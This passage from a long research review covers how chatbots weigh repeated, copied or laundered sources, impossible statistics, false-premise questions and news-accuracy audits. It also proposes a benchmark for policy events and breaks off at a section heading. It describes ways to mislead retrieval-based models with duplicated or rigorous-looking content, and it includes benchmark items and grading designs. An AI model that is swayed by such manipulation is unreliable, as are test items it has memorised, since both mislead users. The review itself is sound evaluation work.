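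|---|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 30.04 | Social media |
| Two users each have an identical table | 33.90 | Social media |
| Two users' names stand above a single table | 6.17 | Government |

A model that had favoured the agency by 10 points would typically favour the user by about 20 after seeing the user's table twice, even though repeating a claim adds no new evidence for it. Replacing the repeated name with a second user's name added less than 4 points, so the repeated text accounted for most of the shift.

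It is harder to judge whether 6 points for a second name is too little, because the prompt didn't indicate whether the two users learned the date separately.

Most models also favoured an unsourced table that appeared twice over a sourced one that appeared once. An assistant with this bias toward repetition would have been easy to mislead in the ChatGPT case.

A warning in the prompt reduced the problem but rarely solved it. The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." Most models moved only part of the way back to their original ranking. The exception was the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters.

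### Training a model to ignore repeated text

Schuster and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by training Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the test. Their method needs no judgement about which source is right:

1. They made two versions of the model. The "teacher" stayed frozen, while the "student" had a small set of extra parameters that training could adjust.
2. They showed the teacher a pair of conflicting tables, once each, and recorded its probabilities for A and B.
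3. They showed the student the same pair in two forms, one identical to the teacher's and one with a table repeated.
4. They adjusted the student so that both of its answers moved closer to the teacher's answer.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, has one term for each form:

Loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, repetition).

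D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The 0.2 term penalises changes to the student's ordinary source preferences, and the 0.8 term penalises changes in its answer caused by the repeated table.

In an invented example, the teacher gives A 70% and B 30%. The student gives 65% and 35% without repetition, but 40% and 60% when B's table appears twice. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.65) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.35), or about 0.006, without repetition, and by the same formula about 0.184 with it. The loss is 0.2 × 0.006 + 0.8 × 0.184, or about 0.148. Nearly all of it comes from the case with the repeated table, so training adjusts the student's answer most in that case.

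The researchers finished with 200 steps that used only the 0.2 term's comparison, to restore more of the original preferences. They trained the student on newspapers and named people, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, which it hadn't seen in training. For the test, they also added a prompt telling the model to assess the sources' credibility.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
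|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 points (down 79.2%) | 29.6 → 21.5 points (72.5% kept) |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points (down 78.3%) | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

This is a large improvement, but it reflects the combined effect of the training and the prompt. The preference for government over social media also nearly tripled, so the method didn't simply preserve the model's earlier preferences.

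The researchers acknowledge that a short program that deleted identical tables would have done the same job in this experiment. Copied news reports are harder to remove because editors cut and reword them. The training examples also never included a second report that deserved weight. A student model trained this way might learn to ignore agreement between two reporters who had each read an order, as well as agreement between two websites that had copied one story. Developers should test for this before using the method in an assistant.

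### Copied news and newer models

Newer versions have replaced all thirteen of these models, and tables about Sarah Kim don't look much like news. Later experiments with more realistic text and, in some cases, much stronger models suggest that the best recent models handle copies far better, mainly when the prompt makes the copying clear.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, began by measuring how common copying is. Their software linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles, published from 2017 to 2019, to a near-copy at another outlet. They then gave four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

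| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as expected, since they had no way to tell the difference. The change in acceptance from one report to three copies matters more. It was huge for the two small models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, which is a weakness because rewording a story is easy.

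Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note by accepting 0% of the claims. If three copies amount to one report, it should have accepted about as many claims as it did with one report, which was 64%. Its behaviour made more sense when it could also answer "Unsure", which it chose for 89% of single reports and for all the copies that came with the note.

Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, gave twelve models sets of five pages about invented subjects. In one set, every page dates a town called Veramoor to 1204, but the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Seven models presented such claims as established fact in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%. Those five weren't rejecting everything, since they accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims that rested on independent records.

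In a stricter version of the test, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the links between pages revealed whether a claim had one origin or two. GPT-5.5 treated 4 of 100 claims as established when they had one origin and 93 when they had two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 53 and 62, so the links made little difference to it. Its good score in the earlier test probably came from reacting to the forum writer's admission. False reports about policy seldom contain such an admission, so an assistant needs to be able to follow the links between pages.

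The most recent of these tests measured how much weight a model gave to reports that shared a source. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) set puzzles about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Two sources each gave three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt specified how closely the errors in each source's reports were related, so every puzzle had an exact correct answer.

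Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they are copies. At two levels in between, the correct weights are 1.70 and 1.27. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched both almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that ran without extended reasoning, gave pure copies a weight of 2.9, almost as if they were independent. GPT-6 Luna instead gave all the reports too little weight.

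Shao and colleagues also tested an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. This made Haiku's answers more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when they were independent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, which also made their answers worse when the reports were independent. "Count each source once" is therefore a poor general rule for an assistant, because two articles in one newspaper may rest on separate interviews.

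The strongest current models can evidently work out how much weight to give copied reports when they know which reports depend on each other. News pages rarely include this information, so an assistant has to trace the copies itself.

Software can filter out some copied reports before the model answers. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and showed the model only one report from each group of detected copies. This cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9%, or to 14% when an AI had reworded the copies. Comparing the text alone linked none of 200 reworded articles to their originals, so the researchers also checked whether the later report named anyone or anything missing from the earlier one. A report with new names is more likely to contain separate reporting. But this check identified only 17% of the naturally occurring articles that drew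 on the same source.

A model can also recognize that a claim has a weak origin, then lose that information when it passes on its work. Many research assistants have one model read the pages and another write the answer from a summary. In the LaunderBench test, GPT-4o correctly marked 97 of 100 weak claims, but called 76 of them established when it answered from its own summary. Attaching its verdict to the summary as a separate label cut that number to 3. When an assistant works from summaries, it should pass on findings such as "all five pages rely on one forum post" along with the facts.

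Developers could also reward a model for checking where evidence originally came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that grades search assistants' work. The grader has to list the origin of each cited source's evidence, and an answer passes only if its sources have at least two separate origins. This would be too strict as a universal rule, because the published text of an order is enough to establish what the order says.

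### Impossible statistics in a group chat

A single source can also mislead a model by looking rigorous. Pradhan and Goley of Amazon tested six models on workplace chats in which four sources disagreed about a number. The models were Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. In one scenario, investors want to know what share of its customers a company keeps. The others concern the return on an advertising campaign and the spread of a disease.

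The researchers varied how an analyst in the chat justified the figure. The analyst might give it without support, describe a sound method, or add valid or impossible statistics to that description. For example, the analyst claims that 75% of customers stay, based on 2,400 accounts. The valid version adds a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the sample, of 72% to 78%. The impossible version gives 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require millions of accounts. With 2,400 accounts, the interval would be about 73.3% to 76.7%.

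To measure how far the analyst pulled an answer away from the others, Pradhan and Goley defined the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (model's answer − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources).

An SPI of 0 means the model gave the others' average, and 1 means it gave the analyst's figure. Suppose the others average 82%, the analyst says 49%, and the model answers 55%. The SPI is (55 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82), which is −27 ÷ −33, or about 0.82, so the model moved about 82% of the way from the others' average to the analyst's figure.

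When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, giving a sound method with valid statistics raised the SPI by an average of 0.445 compared with a bare claim. That is reasonable, since only the analyst explained the figure. Scientific jargon had little effect when it didn't suit the question.

Adding impossible statistics to the description of the method had about 74% of the effect of adding valid ones. For example, if valid statistics raised the SPI from 0.50 to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.57. Impossible statistics should have had no effect, or arguably should have lowered the SPI.

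The results differ widely between scenarios, which the average doesn't show. The next table gives the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the answer. If all four had equal influence, each share would be 25%.

| Scenario and model | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Customers, Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
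| Customers, GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Disease, Opus 4.5 | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 61% | 69% | 76% |

In the customer scenario, the absurdly narrow interval made these three models hardly any more likely to believe the analyst. In the disease scenario, the impossible statistic was more persuasive than the valid one. The analyst claimed a correlation of 0.97 between two measures of infection, but measures this noisy can't correlate above about 0.75. Anyone who doesn't know that limit will see 0.97 as a better result than the valid version's 0.71. The models discounted some impossible numbers, but mainly when the flaw was obvious.

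### Noticing a flaw and relying on the source anyway

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's claim by itself and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so they counted only reviews that named the actual flaw. In the customer scenario, between 95% and 100% of reviews named it. For the disease claim, five models named it in at least 75% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in 20%.

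In the advertising scenario, an analyst compared 14 regions, seven of which had the advertisements. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions from 14, so the smallest possible p-value, the probability of so strong a result by chance, is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. Even when the models had nothing else to read, none named this flaw in more than 23% of reviews, so they trusted the result during the chat because they didn't know it was flawed, rather than because they failed to use what they could work out.

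The customer scenario is better evidence that models fail to use it. In the group chat, Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in only 15% of its written reasoning, and Sonnet 4.5 in 29%. When they questioned it, Opus still endorsed the analyst 65% of the time and Sonnet 48%. In one case Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" but still described the analyst's figure as "the most methodologically rigorous" and gave it as its answer.

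The researchers changed two things at once, which weakens the comparison. In the review, the model read one claim and had to look for errors, while in the chat it read four claims and had to estimate a number. Some of the difference may come from the task rather than from the other sources.

The researchers checked this by adding instructions to the chat. A general request to evaluate sources critically had almost no effect. They then told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and separately gave them a checklist of the kinds of flaws to look for. The numbers below are changes in SPI. A useful instruction would lower trust in impossible statistics without changing trust in valid ones.

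| Model | "Verify": impossible | "Verify": valid | Checklist: impossible | Checklist: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | −0.19 | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the prompts produced blanket scepticism, meaning that models which trusted bad statistics less also trusted good ones less. This fits Sonnet and OLMo under the "verify" instruction. It seems too strong for Opus under that instruction or GPT-5.4 with the checklist, since both lost much more trust in the impossible numbers than in the valid ones. Still, an assistant won't normally have a checklist written by someone who already knows the flaws.

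An assistant judging a lobbying letter with footnotes would do better to check the important figure separately before comparing the letter with other sources. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because nobody tested whether the result of a separate check would change the final estimate. The LaunderBench result is somewhat encouraging, since GPT-4o's answers improved when its verdict on the origin came with the summary.

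### Conflicts of interest and what training teaches

Speakers in policy disputes often have something to gain, and some of the workplace chats disclosed such interests. The disclosures had little effect on the SPI, raising it by 0.018 on average. This seems worrying for an assistant that has to weigh an investor's claim about a bill, though the disclosures were often vague. In the customer scenario, for example, the analyst might add, "Same model I built when I sourced them," which hints at a stake in the deal but could also be read as evidence of experience. A plain statement that the analyst would earn a bonus if the deal went ahead would have been a better test.

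The researchers also looked for the cause inside Qwen and OLMo, whose internal activity outsiders can examine. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity whether a claim's statistics were valid. When the model read only the claim, the probes scored 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When the model read the four-source chat, the scores were 0.52 and 0.56. This suggests the models mostly didn't detect the invalid statistics in the chat, though the probes could have missed a more complicated internal signal.

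OLMo's developers publish versions from several stages of its training, so Pradhan and Goley could see whether later stages helped. The gap in SPI between sound and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, but the gap between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. The researchers think this is because published statistics are almost always consistent, so a model that learns from published text gains little by checking them. They suggest training on examples in which some numbers are wrong and the model has to find out which.

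## Tests of chatbots on live news

In experiments with invented facts, researchers can change one feature of a page at a time, but they also give the model the pages. An assistant answering questions about live news has to find the pages itself. The February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues included that step. Six commercial chatbots answered questions about each day's stories from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions per service per day from these stories, or 2,100 in all.

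### Accuracy and links

Each question was about one detail from a story, such as a figure, a place or a quote, and the wrong options were meant to be plausible. For example, one question was how soon President Trump said the world would learn whether the US would strike Iran. The right answer was 10 days, and the other options included 48 hours and two weeks.

| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers with at least one link |
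|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash made an error on about one in 22 questions, and GPT-5 on about one in seven. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, which may have given it a small advantage. The researchers estimate any such advantage at roughly one point, which is more than its lead over Grok. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released newer models since, so the ranking is out of date.

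Chatbots that linked to sources more often weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-5 came second for links and fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro came last for links and third for accuracy. The rank correlation between linking and accuracy is 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could easily be chance with only six chatbots. The two could still be weakly related, but a reader can't tell that an answer is right just because it includes links.

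Most chatbots also rarely linked to the BBC. Grok did so in 28.5% of answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The BBC tells many AI companies' programs not to collect its pages, so these differences probably reflect which companies comply as well as which chatbots search well. Claude still got 90.4% of its answers right, which means it mostly found the same details in other outlets. An assistant instructed to prefer original sources can't do so when it can't access them.

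All these scores come from multiple-choice questions, which make the task easier. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on which of three AI graders marked them. The drop ranged from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered only some of the questions, to 22 for GPT-4o mini. The graders marked "I could not find" as wrong, which is fair when measuring how much a chatbot knows but doesn't distinguish chatbots that admit they found no answer from those that confidently give a wrong one.

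### Finding the wrong page, or choosing it

The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers in the main test, and three AI models sorted them by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot found too little relevant material. In 32.7%, it relied on a page about the same subject that gave different details. Together these account for 71.5% of the errors, so Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main weakness. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the right page. The percentages are approximate because all three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors.

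Some chatbots found the right figure and chose another, so a better search engine wouldn't fix all of the 71.5%. Asked for the budget of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry*, Claude found pages that put it at less than C$5 million per episode, just under C$3 million, and "about $3.6 million". The BBC had reported less than C$5 million and converted this to US$3.6 million. Claude answered C$3.6 million because it was the most specific figure, mistaking US dollars for Canadian ones.

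Gemini 3 Pro made a similar mistake on a policy question about how much tariffs had raised in 2025. It found figures of $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion, and chose $320 billion because a news report described it as money the government had "collected". But that figure included excise duties as well as customs duties. The BBC's figure was $240 billion. A careful answer would have explained what each figure covered, but no multiple-choice option allowed that.

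Errors about a measure's status look rare in these results. Only 23 of the wrong answers dropped or misapplied a qualifier, for example by confusing "proposed" with "enacted", and 27 confused periods of time or gave outdated information. These low numbers are weak evidence about policy questions, because the test mostly asked for names, numbers and places. The researchers also think many errors about time ended up in the group for pages with different details, such as when a chatbot gave the date of a vote instead of the date of the decree that followed it.

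### The gap in Hindi

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. Web search also helped less in Hindi, adding about 15 points to GPT-5's score, compared with 31 on the questions for the US and Canada.

The chatbots could read and write Hindi well enough, but they often failed to find the Hindi story and used an English page instead. For Hindi questions, they linked to English Wikipedia more often than to any Hindi news outlet. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10%. The BBC's Hindi story gave 7%, while English shipping reports gave 10–12%.

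Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots did worse on in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from computers in the United States, where search engines may favour English pages, so someone asking from Delhi might get better results. Still, the finding matters to anyone who asks about an Indian state's new rule, because the English coverage may be about a national law on the same subject.

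### Questions with a false premise

People often ask questions that assume something false. Someone who had read the false reports about ChatGPT in November 2025 might have asked, "Why did ChatGPT stop giving medical advice?" To test such cases, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news. They added a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer", which was the correct answer.

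For example, the BBC had reported that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the percentage according to the Heritage Foundation instead. A chatbot that recognised the number but ignored the name would choose 53%.

The four chatbots in this test got 88–96% of ordinary questions right over the same days, but only 19–70% of the altered ones. Random guessing would have scored about 17%.

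| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Gemini noticed the most false premises, but Grok gave the most right answers. The researchers counted a false premise as noticed if the chatbot's reasoning pointed out or corrected the mistake, but they judged accuracy only by the option it chose. Claude could therefore remark that the number came from another organisation and still choose 53%. Grok could search for a Heritage Foundation figure, find none and choose "Insufficient information" without pointing out that anything was wrong with the question.

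The researchers credit Grok's result to its strong search. That is plausible, but they tested only four chatbots, and a chatbot that gave up quickly could also score well by choosing the right option. A chatbot that notices a mistake in the question helps the user even if it then chooses the wrong option, because its explanation warns them about the mistake. GPT-5 gave no such warning in 64% of cases. One question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. and said he had just died. GPT-5 gave a name without mentioning that it was his father who had died.

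Chatbots did much better in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the example "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled the monastery, and every chatbot caught the error.

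Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the questions were also easier in one respect. Journalists refute propaganda about a famous monastery, so a chatbot that searches will find the refutation, whereas nobody publishes a correction saying that the Heritage Foundation did not produce a particular percentage. False premises about policy can be of either kind. By 4 November 2025, a search could find OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT had changed, but perhaps no page corrects a user who confuses two of the Pentagon's letters to Anthropic.

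### The broadcasters' study of 2025

The best-known figures on chatbots and news are older and show much worse performance. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in 14 languages. The BBC led the study with the EBU. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, and at least one problem of any size in 81%.

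| Kind of significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sources missing, wrong or not supporting the claim | 31% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% |
| Too little context | 14% |

Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots. The difference was almost entirely in sourcing, where Gemini had problems in 72% of its answers. All four chatbots had accuracy problems in 18–22% of their answers.

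Some of the inaccuracies were about law. Gemini told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, but the change in British law banned selling and supplying them. Others came from mixing old and new pages. In May 2025, Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current Pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April.

The questions that chatbots answered worst resemble policy disputes. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 46% of answers about how he had calculated his tariffs, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The EBU attributes the difficulty to fast-changing facts, complicated timelines, fine detail and the need to separate fact from opinion.

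The broadcasters' interest in getting credit for their journalism also matters, because they judged answers that often cited their own reporting. They began each question with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type and which may have made sourcing failures more common. But they published their criteria and many examples, so readers can check much of the work.

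EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstated the study's results. Its title gives the frequency as "45% of the time", but that figure also includes answers that gave no source or too little background, and an accurate answer without a source doesn't misrepresent anything. An assistant that cites the figure should describe it as the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind.

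In the BBC's part of the work, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used different questions and, in some cases, different versions of the products.

The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the study regularly, but no second international round seems to have appeared. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure, which by then described products more than a year old.

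Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* compares repeated answers to 22 of these questions. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A few contradicted their own earlier answers, so asking each question only once will miss part of the problem.

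### How "over 90% correct" and "45% with a problem" can both hold

The two studies' numbers differ partly because chatbots improved in the nine months between them, but also because the studies measured different things.

| | February 2026 test | Broadcasters' study, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | One detail from that day's BBC story | "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" |
| Form of answer | One of five options | Free text with sources |
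| What counted as failure | The wrong option | A significant problem with facts, sources, context, or the handling of opinion |
| Headline result | Four of six chatbots above 90% | 45% of answers with a significant problem |

A chatbot that does well on single facts can still make mistakes in a large share of its longer answers, because each added fact is another chance for error. For illustration, if a chatbot gets each fact right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer with four facts will contain at least one error 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). With twelve facts, this rises to 46%.

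The same answer could pass one test and fail the other. If a chatbot had correctly chosen $240 billion for the tariff revenue but linked to an unrelated page, Suzgun's team would have counted a success, while the broadcasters would have recorded a serious sourcing problem. Jordaan (2026) similarly reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

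The February test is the better guide for a user who wants one date or name. When someone asks what a new order means for their company, the answer will run to several paragraphs, and the criteria from the broadcasters' test fit it better, although that test's numbers are old.

### AI-written pages among the sources

Neither study checked who had written the pages that the chatbots cited. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) typed 712 questions on politics, health and the environment into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They then used Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, to check the text of the pages linked in the answers. Pangram classed about 16% of the distinct pages as AI-generated. All four chatbots cited such pages, and the share was highest for questions about the environment.

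Detectors make mistakes, but probably not enough to explain this result. If Pangram had wrongly flagged 2% of human-written pages and missed no AI-written ones, the true share would still be about 14%. If it had also missed some AI-written pages, the true share would be higher.

The 16% is a share of distinct pages, so each page counts once however often the chatbots cite it. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the chatbots cited a fairly small set of websites repeatedly and many others only a few times. The AI-written share of the citations a typical user sees could therefore be quite different from 16%.

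AI-written text can be accurate, and the audit didn't test whether these pages were. For policy news, the more serious worry is that the pages may not be independent sources, because a program that only rewrites news stories adds no more evidence than the copies of NEXTA's post did. The problem may be worse where good outlets block AI companies. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research that found reputable news sites block AI programs more often than sites that carry misinformation do.

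### Why one trusted outlet can't test the weighing of sources

Suzgun and colleagues had good reasons to use only the BBC. It has local journalists and similar standards in all six languages, and each question needed one answer that a computer could mark. But this made the BBC's story right by definition, so the test can measure whether a chatbot finds what the BBC reported, but not whether the chatbot should have believed the report.

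Several of the published errors are debatable. The BBC wrote that Bad Bunny had played the Super Bowl half-time show to an audience of 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro found that figure for the whole game, and figures of 128.2 million and 135 million for the show. It chose 135 million and was marked wrong. The 128.2 million figure came from the ratings company Nielsen, so Gemini's choice was doubtful, but the official answer may also have been wrong. In another case, the BBC gave the average audience of *Dawson's Creek* as about six million. Grok calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season and was also marked wrong. The researchers acknowledge that some of their questions penalise such answers.

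When sources conflict, the best answer is often to say that they conflict, but no option in the main test allowed this. By the time a BBC story appears, a journalist has usually decided which official to believe and which rumour to leave out, so a chatbot that finds the story doesn't have to make those judgements itself.

Marking chatbots against one outlet's stories can penalise correct answers. If the questions had come from BusinessDay's November 2025 story, for example, chatbots would have had to agree that OpenAI had turned ChatGPT into "an educational tool". A chatbot that read the policy and disagreed would have been marked wrong. Adding a second outlet wouldn't help much if both had copied the same post.

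### A proposed test for policy events

A test of how assistants handle policy disputes needs to grade answers against the evidence, not against one outlet's reporting. Nobody has yet shown that the design proposed below works.

1. Choose policy events that happened after the assistants' training cutoffs. For each event pick several dates, some just before and some just after an important document became public.
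2. For each date, save what was online by then, including original documents, news stories, copies, commentary and outdated pages. Saved copies are necessary because websites edit their pages.
3. Have two people who know the field write the expected answer for each date separately, using only the pages saved for that date. A third person settles their differences, as in the CONFLICTS benchmark.
4. Ask questions in the words that users would choose, including some with false premises, and let the assistant search only the saved pages.
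5. Mark status, scope, attribution, citation support and stated confidence separately.

A test might ask about the Commerce Department's letter on Claude Fable 5 with the question "Has the US government banned Claude Fable?" The same answer would be marked differently depending on the date.

| What is marked | Good answer on 13 June 2026 | Good answer on 17 June | Good answer on 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
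| Status | Restriction in force since 12 June | Still in force | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| Scope | Foreign access; Anthropic cut off everyone else | "Foreign persons", which leaves out green-card holders | No licence needed any more |
| Attribution | Terms of the letter credited to Anthropic and Axios | Terms credited to the letter | Withdrawal credited to Lutnick |
| Citation support | The linked page states the claim | The same | The same |
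| Stated confidence | High that Fable is offline, lower on the exact terms | High on both | High that the restriction has ended |

The people who write the expected answers must not use hindsight. On 13 June, an answer that attributed the phrase "foreign national" to Anthropic should pass, because outsiders could not yet check the letter's wording. On 17 June, the same answer should lose the mark for scope, because the letter was public by then. An assistant that correctly guessed the letter's exact terms on 13 June should still lose marks for attribution and confidence.

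Frozen pages also let testers change the evidence deliberately. If they add nine copies of one story, a good assistant's answer should stay the same. If they remove the letter, the answer should become less certain about its terms. They could also swap the names of Anthropic and OpenAI throughout the pages to see whether Claude or ChatGPT describes the company that made it more favorably. Testers can run all of these checks without knowing what actually happened.

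A test on saved pages leaves out the assistant's ordinary search engine, and most errors in the February test arose in finding or choosing pages. The testers could therefore run each question twice, once with the assistant searching the collection and once with it given the half-dozen most important pages. If it passed 60% of the time when it had to search and 85% when it was given the pages, search would account for 25 of the 40 points it lost, and how it read and weighed the pages would account for the other 15. A third run with no pages would show what the model already knew. The Fable letter is a good illustration but would be a poor test for any model that had learned in training how the affair ended.

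The five marks shouldn't be reduced to an average, because an answer with perfect links and the wrong status could still mislead a company about its legal duties. It would be more useful to publish each mark along with the share of answers that pass all five. That share will look low, since an assistant that passes each mark 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time if failures were independent.

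The test would also need many events. The number of events matters more than the number of questions, because ten questions about one letter mostly repeat the same difficulty. With 30 events and a true pass rate of 80%, chance alone would typically move the result by about 7 percentage points in either direction. The five disputes in this reference would be enough to try out the marking, but far too few to rank assistants.

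## Training assistants to state the right degree of confidence

Most of the errors described so far come from believing a page too readily. Assistants also deny events that have happened, usually because those events came after their training cutoff. Training a model to match its confidence to its evidence should reduce both kinds of error, but developers have mostly done this with questions that have one short answer.

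### The capture that ChatGPT denied

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. By a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, President Trump had announced the capture and the US attorney general had announced an indictment. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* describes how the free versions of four chatbots answered when the magazine then asked them why the US had done it.

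ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity also rejected the premise, writing that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources. Claude first said it had no information about an invasion, then searched for and summarised the morning's news.

WIRED called the denials "expected behavior", since this version of ChatGPT had a training cutoff of September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. They blamed the way ChatGPT decides whether to search, and called this "a product defect".

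OpenAI could have fixed the problem by hand during those two days. But a commenter on Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reported that ChatGPT was already answering correctly on the afternoon of 3 January. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, though it fits the Tow Center's explanation, because nobody retrains a model in a few hours. Perplexity said its own error had a different cause, which was that its system had classed the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model.

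The Tow Center called Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it included the words "as of late 2025". That seems too generous, because the answer began by denying the invasion without giving a date.

An AI policy event could easily produce the same mistake. A report that the US government had restricted foreign access to an American chatbot might look like a rumour to a model trained before June 2026. Anthropic put a notice about Claude Fable in Claude Opus 5's system prompt, which guards against this mistake for one event, but a developer can't write a notice for every event in advance.

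### "I have no record of this" and "this did not happen"

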